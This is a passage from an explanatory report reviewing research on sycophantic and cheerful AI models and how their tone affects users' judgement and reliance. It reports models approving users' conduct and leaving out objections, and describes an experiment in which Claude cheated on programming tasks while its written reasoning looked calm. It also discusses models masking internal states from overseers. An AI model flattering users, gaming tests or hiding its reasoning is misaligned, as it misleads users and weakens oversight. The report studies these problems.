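*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, describes the methods in more detail. For the Reddit posts, the researchers limited each model to a bare verdict, so polite wording can't explain the 51%. A coin toss would produce about the same figure. The collection includes no posters whom Reddit had cleared, so the figure alone doesn't show whether models favour the poster or are just bad at these judgements.

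For the other two collections, the researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model took a clear side in 885 of the 3,027 advice replies (29%) and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts (22%). The rest included replies that helped with a request without commenting on the action, which is how an assistant would usually leave out an objection. Human annotators couldn't reliably tell these replies from neutral ones. The overall conclusion stayed the same when the researchers counted these replies in different ways. But the main figures mostly measure open approval, and omission may be more common.

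The tests ran between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the rates are out of date. But the problem seems to persist, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that newer assistants often gave way when users pressured them.

### What approval does to the person who gets it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post, read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour, and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table compares the ratings of people who received approval with those of people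 who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

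The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which is the more realistic test. 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants had less reason to consider it.

Yet people preferred the approving AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted it slightly more, and said they were about 13% more likely to use it again. They did not seem to notice the flattery. According to the preprint, participants called the AI "objective" or "fair" about as often whether it approved or disapproved. A company that relied on ratings would have chosen the version that left people less willing to apologise.

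It is harder to say that approval distorted people's judgement, because the critical GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants in the live chat must have behaved well, and the critical model could have been the one that misled them. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, at least if one accepts Reddit's verdicts.

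The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the gaps combine any effect of approval with any effect of criticism. The researchers left it out partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. That tendency is the study's best evidence about omitted disagreement, because if people read a reply with no verdict as favourable, an assistant can encourage a bad decision without praising it.

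Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that advice from real people brings "social friction", which is unpleasant but teaches us how to get on with others (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). The experiments were too short to test whether people who rely on chatbots lose this skill. Dana Calacci, who studies AI's social effects, told the magazine that sycophancy tends to get worse in longer interactions, so an eight-round chat may understate the problem.

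### Whether tone or agreement made the difference

The experiment with 804 people varied tone separately from agreement, which few studies of sycophancy do. The researchers started with approving replies that GPT-4o had written to four Reddit posts. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply to disapprove, using the human critics' arguments but keeping its own style. It also rewrote all the replies in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", without changing their content. Each participant read one of four versions of a reply, approving or disapproving, in a warm or a neutral tone.

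Approval raised people's belief that they were right by about two points. Tone had no significant effect on that belief or on their willingness to make amends, and it didn't change the effect of approval. With about 200 people reading each version, the experiment could have missed a small effect of tone, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the effect of approval. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to fix the problem.

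But the experimenters fixed the verdict in advance. Every disapproving reply stated that the person was in the wrong, however warm it sounded, so nobody read a reply in which the friendly tone had weakened or replaced the criticism. In ordinary use, an assistant produces its verdict and tone together. If it becomes less likely to object when it writes warmly, as the mistakes after warmth training suggest it might, tone could still do harm by changing the verdict, which the experiment did not test. The warm tone was also more intimate than bubbly, so the result may not apply to emojis and "Great question!"

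### Whether a model can represent an objection it doesn't voice

When an assistant praises the coffee van, it may have failed to work out that the plan loses money, or it may have the information and leave it out. One test is to give it the same plan in a new conversation and ask for a list of flaws. If it finds the £1,000 loss, it was able to find it the first time, but it may not have computed it while writing the praise.

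To check that, researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If these differed reliably between sound and flawed plans even when the model praised both, the model would be representing a problem that it didn't mention. Sofroniew and colleagues did not run this test in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they found that a model's internal representations can differ from the tone of its writing.

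They began with 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories in which a character experienced each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. For each emotion they computed a vector, which is a list of numbers marking a direction in the network's activity:

vector for "gloomy" = average activations on gloomy stories − average activations across all the emotions

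The more a new text moves the activations in that direction, the more strongly the model is representing gloom. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active before the model began its reply. Adding a vector to the activations also changed what the model wrote, so the vectors influence its behaviour.

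None of this shows that Claude feels anything, and *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) points out that its developers don't claim it does. The paper compares the findings with research on emotion in people and animals and finds only a partial match. Emotions in living things reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the vectors changed Claude's output without doing this. "Gloomy" is best understood here as the name of a concept that affects the model's writing.

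Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the model before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained network into an assistant. Post-training lowered the activation of "enthusiastic" and of some intense negative emotions, such as "exasperated", and raised that of "reflective" and "gloomy", so the model became more subdued in general.

This complicates the idea that training makes models cheerful. If preference training always made models more cheerful, the "enthusiastic" vector should have become more active. The result may reflect Anthropic's own choices, since the company had spent more than a year telling Claude to leave out compliments, and it can't be extended to GPT-4o or the chatty version of Llama 4. The vector's activity also doesn't directly measure how cheerful the writing is. Finding out whether post-training made Claude's writing less cheerful would require counting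 the markers of cheerfulness in its replies before and after.

A more active "gloomy" vector may simply accompany a more serious style of answer, which would suit a model that has to discuss debts and illnesses. So it doesn't show that Claude hides gloom behind a pleasant manner, either.

The researchers warn that training a model not to express emotions might leave its representations of them in place and teach it to mask them, and that this masking could spread to other behaviour. They didn't train a model that way to test this. However, in one of their experiments, strengthening the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more often on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Sometimes its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while it cheated, so a reader couldn't have detected the model's state from its tone.

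The same could happen with disagreement. If a developer penalises replies that sound critical, the model may learn to overlook flaws, or it may still represent them but stop mentioning them. Users would see the same cheerful reply either way. The difference would matter more to the developer, who might be able to recover an unstated objection by monitoring the model's activations, but only if the model still forms one.

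### The case for tact

Criticism is useful only if the person takes it in, and someone who feels insulted may stop reading. Research on teaching partly supports this defence of softening. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), David Yeager and colleagues had teachers write their usual critical comments on the essays of 44 seventh-grade students. The researchers then attached one of two notes at random. One note explained that the teacher had high expectations and believed the student could meet them, while the other only introduced the comments as feedback. Among Black students, 17% revised their essays after the plain note and about 70% after the encouraging one, compared with 62% and 87% among white students.

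With so few students, the true effects could be much smaller. But the design is close to a style ablation, because the note changed while the criticism stayed the same. The encouraging note expressed confidence in the student without praising the essay, which a teacher can do honestly even when the essay is bad. It also gave the student a reason to read the criticism as help.

Other kinds of encouragement may work less well. Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 measured effects of feedback in their 1996 review, *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*. Feedback improved performance on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative. They argued that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and towards the person. On that view, an assistant would do better to tell the owner that the station is a good location than to call them a born entrepreneur.

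The chatbot evidence is weaker. In the experiment that varied tone, warm criticism made people no more willing to apologise than neutral criticism did. But participants were only imagining that they were at fault, and tact may matter more to people whose own work or conduct is under discussion. Even the neutral criticism was polite, so the experiment didn't compare tact with rudeness.

Tone did affect what the researchers call moral trust, a rating of the AI's honesty and good will on a scale from 0 to 7. In the neutral tone, approving replies scored about 0.6 points higher than disapproving ones. According to the regression, this advantage almost vanished in the warm tone. Part of the change, according to the preprint, came from the disapproving replies, which gained about 0.4 points when they sounded friendly. If the result holds up, a warm manner could let an assistant disagree without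 losing its users to a more flattering rival. But the result barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so another team would need to repeat it before a company relied on it.

Models can apparently be both firm and warm, since Pulipaka and colleagues reduced sycophancy with a prompt that asked for both. For the owner of the coffee van, the reply that praises the location and then gives all the figures would meet that standard. It would be less suitable for someone about to sign a lease on their phone between meetings, who might read only the line about the station and miss the £1,000 loss. That person needs the loss in the first sentence, before any compliment.

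## Whether users rely more on a cheerful assistant

An assistant's mistakes and its failures to hedge or object do harm when users act on its answers. Several experiments have tested whether a cheerful tone makes users more likely to act on them. In the three most relevant experiments, researchers added greetings, compliments or emojis while trying to keep the content the same. These experiments test cheerfulness more directly than the warmth training that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

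Cheerfulness could increase reliance. Users may take an assistant's friendly manner as a sign of good intentions and so trust it more, and people who trust an assistant tend to accept more of its answers. Cheerfulness could also reduce reliance, because a compliment that every user receives can seem insincere, and users who notice the flattery may wonder about its purpose. Emojis may also make a source seem less competent. Or tone may make little difference, because people decide whether to accept an answer based on habit, what they already know or the answer itself. If some users trust a cheerful assistant more and others trust it less, average reliance could stay the same even if the tone affected nearly everyone.

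### Why right and wrong answers need separate counts

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table shows how many of these answers users accept when the assistant's tone is neutral, and three possible outcomes when it is cheerful.

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Cheerful, case A | 70 | 10 | 80 |
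| Cheerful, case B | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Cheerful, case C | 60 | 14 | 74 |

In case A the tone helps, because users accept six more right answers, but in case B it leads them to accept six more wrong ones. A researcher who recorded only the total number of accepted answers couldn't tell A from B, and would see no effect in case C, where users accept four more wrong answers and four fewer right ones.

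### Greetings in a trivia game

In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) adapted their earlier game with Marvin to test the effect of greetings. Fifty people each played 60 rounds of trivia with help from two AI agents. Both agents used the same expressions of certainty and doubt, but one began half of its replies with a greeting. As before, players saw only the opening of each reply, such as "I'm happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's". They gained points for relying on the agent if it was right, lost points if it was wrong, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up. The points didn't affect their pay. Because everyone played with both agents, the researchers could account for some people being more trusting than others.

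The table shows how each greeting changed players' ratings of the agent and their reliance on it, in per cent.

| Greeting | Warmth | Competence | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.17 | +7.27 | +2.87 |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.83 | +15.30 | +2.53 |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.83 | +10.43 | +1.13 |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.53 | +2.80 | +0.13 |
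| An offer to assist | +12.67 | +4.83 | +1.73 |
| Average | +33.21 | +8.13 | +1.68 |

The greetings made the agent seem much warmer but hardly changed how much players relied on it. If the reliance figures are percentage points, someone who relied on the plain agent in 50 rounds out of 100 would rely on the greeting agent in about 52. Greater warmth didn't always bring greater reliance. The offer to assist raised perceived warmth the least, but it raised reliance more than "Thank you for the question!" did.

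Perceived competence rose slightly, which counts against the idea that friendliness makes an assistant seem less able. By contrast, an AI judge in the comparison by Cho and colleagues found most models' friendly replies less professional. But a single polite sentence is a much milder change than an instruction to be friendly throughout.

The paper's abstract gives a far larger figure, reporting that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. Zhou and colleagues grouped players by how their impression of the greeting agent differed from their impression of the plain one, and compared reliance between the groups. Every player had seen the same kinds of greeting, so the 30% gap measures a difference between people and can't be the effect of adding a greeting.

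An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose the greetings impress 25 of the 50 players, who rely on the agent 16.7 points more, and put off the other 25, who rely on it 13.3 points less. The gap between the two groups is 30 points, but the average effect is only 1.7. The players also rated the agents after the game, so choosing to rely on an agent may have led them to rate it as more competent.

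Perceived competence alone accounted for 33% of the variation in reliance. Adding perceived warmth, human-likeness and the identity of the player raised that to only 34%. A friendly manner may therefore increase reliance mainly when it also makes an assistant seem capable, though this evidence is only correlational.

Other features of the conversation had larger effects than greetings. In a separate experiment, 50 new players relied on moderately confident wording, such as "I think it's", 58.5% of the time when the subject was university mathematics and 49.6% of the time when it was law. That difference is about five times the average effect of a greeting.

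Because the game hid the answers, it can't show whether greetings increased reliance on right answers, wrong answers or both. Hiding them also left players with little to judge by except the wording, so a strong effect of greetings on reliance should have been easy to detect in this game.

### Cheerful mistakes in a quiz

*The Decision to Verify*, by Mert Yazan, Frederik Situmeang and Suzan Verberne, does separate right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. The questions contained traps. One asked which country had the most forest per person, and the chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which has plenty of forest but is a French territory. The right answer at the time was Suriname.

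The researchers had GPT-4.1 write neutral answers and then had a warm version of the chatbot rewrite them. Each rewrite opened with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Each participant saw only one version throughout. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or ask a different chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

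The main results are coefficients from logistic regressions. A coefficient of b means the cheerful tone multiplied the odds of an outcome by e^b. The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed if tone had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | p |
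|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with a right answer | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Agreeing, all answers together | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | 0.347 |
| Answering correctly overall | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.225 |

If someone would accept the neutral chatbot's wrong answer 40% of the time, doubling the odds raises that to about 58%, a far larger change than any greeting produced in the trivia game. But the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from an 8% increase in the odds to nearly a fourfold increase, so the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 72%.

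The simplest reading of the coefficients is that the cheerful tone made people agree more with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The researchers emphasise the increase when it was wrong, but the increase when it was right was almost as large (0.66 against 0.72), and the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Only one of the two effects was statistically significant, but both were close to the threshold.

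People agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers without becoming significantly less accurate, partly because each question had four options. A participant who switched from another wrong option to the chatbot's wrong option would agree more often but score no worse. The study was also too small to rule out a fall in accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Across all the questions, any extra right answers that people accepted would have offset the extra wrong ones.

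How much this matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose someone accepts 70% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Based on the estimated effects, they would accept 82% of the cheerful version's right answers and 58% of its wrong ones. The table shows the results over 100 answers.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Right answers accepted, neutral | Right answers accepted, cheerful | Wrong answers accepted, neutral | Wrong answers accepted, cheerful |
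|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 41 | 20 | 29 |
| 90% | 63 | 74 | 4 | 6 |

When the chatbot is right half the time, as in the quiz, the cheerful tone adds six right answers and nine wrong ones. When it is right 90% of the time, the tone adds eleven right answers and two wrong ones. Making half the answers wrong is a sensible way to collect enough mistakes to study, but it exaggerates the harm that the same tone would do in an accurate assistant. Even so, two extra mistakes could outweigh eleven extra right answers if the mistakes were about medicines.

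The result needs repeating, because the researchers tested tone in eight main regressions and it was significant only in this one. If tone had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result. The tests overlap, so the exact figure is different. In the result's favour, the researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement.

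The other reason is that the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. These participants may not have been trying, or they may have been the ones who relied on the chatbot most. If the cheerful chatbot produced more such heavily reliant participants, excluding them would hide part of its effect.

Tone didn't predict whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Participants seemed to have settled habits, since 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to open such pages. Checking the web didn't predict accuracy either, perhaps because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results.

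The researchers suggest that cheerfulness influences people without their noticing, because only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining how they decided what to trust. But nobody had asked participants about tone, so this is weak evidence. The seven also disagreed. One said the enthusiasm had helped to win their trust, while another complained that the chatbot "was frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

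### Advice about a flood barrier

The same three researchers then tested a decision with no correct answer. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about Harborview, an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants chose whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After talking to an assistant that used prepared arguments to suggest that the experts had exaggerated the risks, they answered both questions again.

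The assistant had four versions. The warm ones praised the participant's questions and added emojis, and the personalised ones explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The table shows how far confidence in the experts fell and how many participants who first approved the budget later rejected it.

| Version | Participants | Fall in confidence, in points | Approvers who switched to rejection |
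|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 102 | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral and personalised | 103 | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm | 102 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm and personalised | 100 | 8.2 | 56% |

The neutral assistant without personalisation reduced confidence in the experts the most. Without personalisation, warmth made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive (95% interval 1.1 to 14.3) after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. With personalisation, warmth seemed to make it 4.0 points more persuasive, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that references to a person's background fit a warm manner and clash with a neutral one.

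Decisions barely differed between the warm and neutral assistants. Across the personalised and unpersonalised versions combined, 57% of people who initially approved the budget switched after talking to a warm assistant, and 57% switched after talking to a neutral one. The experiment can't show how many of these changes the assistant caused, because it had no comparison group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant.

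The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, even though it detected no difference. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval of about 11 percentage points either way. An experiment like this would need more than 13,000 initial approvers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 1.68 points in the trivia game. This one had 140 in the neutral group and 151 in the warm group.

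Doubling the odds, as in the quiz, would have raised the switch rate from 57% to about 73%, which is outside that interval. So there probably wasn't an effect that large in the flood barrier experiment. Smaller effects, including those at the lower end of the quiz's interval, would be consistent with both experiments.

The loss of persuasiveness needs the same caution. The researchers calculated that their study had an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a true standardised effect of 0.20, or roughly 9.5 points on the confidence scale. The effect of warmth they found was 0.15, and if that were its true size, a repeat of the study would find it significant only a little more than half the time. Significant effects found in studies with low power tend to be overestimates. The researchers report no equivalent calculation for the decisions.

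After the rewriting, warm answers were about as long as neutral ones but scored as easier to read, even within the bullet points that contained the arguments. Once the analysis included readability, warmth no longer had a significant effect by itself. Because the warm style and the easier wording always appeared together, nobody can tell from these data which reduced the assistant's persuasiveness.

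People usually explain an effect of cheerfulness on reliance by pointing to trust, and here the researchers could test that explanation. They asked participants how comfortable they felt relying on the assistant and how honest and unbiased it seemed. Warmth changed these ratings by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants who considered the assistant honest and unbiased were more likely to reject the budget, but the emojis and compliments didn't make it seem more honest or unbiased.

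Cheerfulness may instead have weakened the arguments by making the assistant seem less serious. The researchers cite a 2018 study by Ella Glikson and colleagues, which found that smiling emoticons in formal messages made the writer seem less competent and no warmer. They also suggest that people may have taken the praise as a sign that the assistant was trying to persuade them. Both explanations fit the neutral assistant's success, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether the assistant seemed manipulative.

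### Flattery, companions and financial advice

Some experiments on related questions measured trust, which may not lead to reliance. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2025 study by Takehiro Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse. But extroversion includes being talkative and assertive as well as cheerful, so the result may have little to do with compliments or emojis.

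Research on chatbots for customers is no clearer. A 2024 study by Ruilin Xiao, Yazan and Situmeang, cited in the same paper, found that a warm style made using a chatbot seem less risky but didn't make people more willing to accept it. Someone who sees less risk might check less carefully, but in the quiz the cheerful tone had no detectable effect on checking.

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) describes an experiment in which people relied less on ChatGPT when it flattered them. Carro gave 50 people the standard version and another 50 a version instructed to agree with whatever they believed. Each person answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died, and then gave a final answer to each. They had to use the model before their final answer to the first question but could ignore it for the other two. Of those with the standard version, 47 (94%) used it and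 followed it all three times, compared with 29 (58%) of those with the flattering version.

This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trusted an approving AI slightly more. The difference in subject could explain the conflict. A model that repeats a user's guess about when Napoleon died doesn't help them, but a user describing a quarrel may take the model's agreement as a fair judgement.

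Carro's result has little to do with tone alone, because the flattering model endorsed factual mistakes in an exaggerated way. She acknowledges that the design can't separate the model's tone from the substance of its answers. She also rejected 70 of the 170 submissions, some because the flattering model had failed to flatter. Submissions from the standard ChatGPT group couldn't be rejected for that reason, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

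Her participants also show why researchers need to measure trust and reliance separately. Sixteen people in the flattery group followed the model every time, although nobody had told them the right answers. Fifteen of them said its answers weren't reliable or accurate. They may have followed it because it agreed with the answers they already had.

Presenting an assistant as friendly may affect users' reliance no more than a friendly tone does. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and another group saw no video. In the second of two studies, the 604 participants then answered eight factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong,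 and half contradicted themselves.

People who had seen the companion video credited language models with more thoughts and feelings, but they didn't agree with Theta significantly more often than people who had seen no video (76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8%). In the first study, people who had seen the companion video trusted the output of language models less than those who had seen the tool video.

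Contradictions in the answers made far more difference. Participants agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones. The machine video widened this gap by making people less willing to accept inconsistent answers. Chen and colleagues didn't vary how Theta wrote, so their study can't show whether a cheerful tone would have changed how often people agreed. It does suggest that people can see an assistant as a companion without accepting more of its answers.

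### Why the results may differ

The three experiments that added cheerfulness asked people to make quite different decisions.

| | Trivia game | Quiz | Flood barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants could judge | The opening words | The full answer and its links | The experts' case and the assistant's arguments |
| Outside sources | None during the game | Any they liked | The experts' assessment |
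| Reward for a good decision | Points only | A small payment | None |
| Effect of a cheerful tone on reliance | Very small increase | Large but uncertain increase | None detected |

The type of decision may explain part of the conflict. In the quiz, people often had to choose between sources that disagreed about an obscure fact, and a pleasant manner could have decided the choice. The assistant in Harborview gave reasons for its view. Participants could consider whether the experts had exaggerated, so they may have had less need to judge the assistant by its manner.

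Yazan and colleagues explain the quiz result in a similar way, arguing that tone matters most when people are uncertain. If so, we would expect tone to matter more when the chatbot was wrong, because its answer was then more likely to conflict with what participants found elsewhere. But the estimated effect of tone was nearly the same when the chatbot was right. That doesn't rule out their explanation, because the questions were confusing throughout. A better test would show everyone the same chatbot answer, vary whether a second source agreed with it, and compare the effect of tone in the two cases.

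Stakes don't explain the pattern well. The quiz, which offered a small reward for accuracy, produced the largest effect. Tone had little or no detectable effect in the trivia game or the flood budget, neither of which had financial consequences for participants. All of these stakes were far lower than those of a medical or financial decision. Someone choosing a drug dose might check more carefully and so be less influenced by tone. But a frightened patient might find a friendly voice harder to question. These experiments give no reason to prefer either prediction.

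Another problem is that the neutral chatbots already seemed friendly. In both experiments by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated the assistant's warmth from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Neutral tone | Cheerful tone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 4.78 | 5.66 | 0.88 |
| Flood barrier | 4.49 | 5.41 | 0.92 |

Both experiments therefore compared a fairly warm assistant with one that was warmer by only about 15% of the scale. If reliance rises steadily with warmth, such a small step would produce a small effect, and replacing a cold assistant with a neutral one might have a larger effect. Cheerfulness could also help up to a point and then start to seem insincere. An experiment with only two levels of warmth can't detect that pattern.

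A stronger experiment would compare cold, neutral, mildly cheerful and very cheerful versions of the same answers. In the table at the start of this report, "Lilongwe." would be the cold version. If people relied equally on the other three versions but much less on the cold one, the studies with a warm baseline would have missed most of the effect of tone.

The comparison in the two experiments is still relevant to a company deciding whether to add "Great question!" to an assistant people already consider friendly. The trivia game and flood barrier results suggest that adding a few cheerful phrases to such an assistant will change reliance very little, but the quiz results are a reason to run a larger test before assuming so. The evidence is less useful for deciding whether to remove all signs of friendliness.

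### What short experiments miss

Participants spent an average of about 20 minutes on the quiz, and half of them finished the flood-barrier study in about 12 minutes. But many people use the same assistant every day for months. The influence of its tone could fade over time, because people who read the same compliment repeatedly may stop noticing it. It could also grow if people start turning to a pleasant assistant first and gradually stop looking elsewhere.

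In the quiz, people's checking habits hardly varied from one question to the next. If tone affects reliance by slowly changing those habits, a six-question quiz would be far too short to detect it. Frequent users trusted chatbots more in both experiments by Yazan and colleagues, though in the flood-barrier study they were no more likely to follow the assistant. Use may build trust, or people who trust chatbots may use them more.

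Experience may also fail to correct misplaced reliance if users don't find out whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five difficult questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or did each half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right model persuaded participants 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

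Everyday use often provides no such feedback. A user who asks for the capital of Malawi may never discover that the answer was wrong, while someone whose code won't run finds out at once. Any effect of a cheerful tone might therefore disappear quickly in programming and persist in questions about history or health.

Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. The model may have complimented people more often when they were already starting to agree, so the association doesn't show that flattery changed anyone's mind.

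Even a very small effect could add up. Suppose someone asks an assistant ten questions a day and a greeting makes them 1.68 percentage points more likely to accept each answer. Over a year they would accept about 61 answers that they would otherwise have rejected or checked. If 10% of those were wrong, they would accept about six more wrong answers and 55 more right ones. This assumes that the effect stays the same all year and is equal for right and wrong answers, and nobody has tested either assumption.

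A company could test both by randomly assigning new users to a cheerful or a neutral default for several months. It would need to record how often users checked or acted on answers whose accuracy it could establish independently. Some people in the cheerful group would turn the cheerfulness down or stop using the product, probably those who distrusted the tone most. Leaving them out of the analysis would make a cheerful assistant look more trusted than it was.
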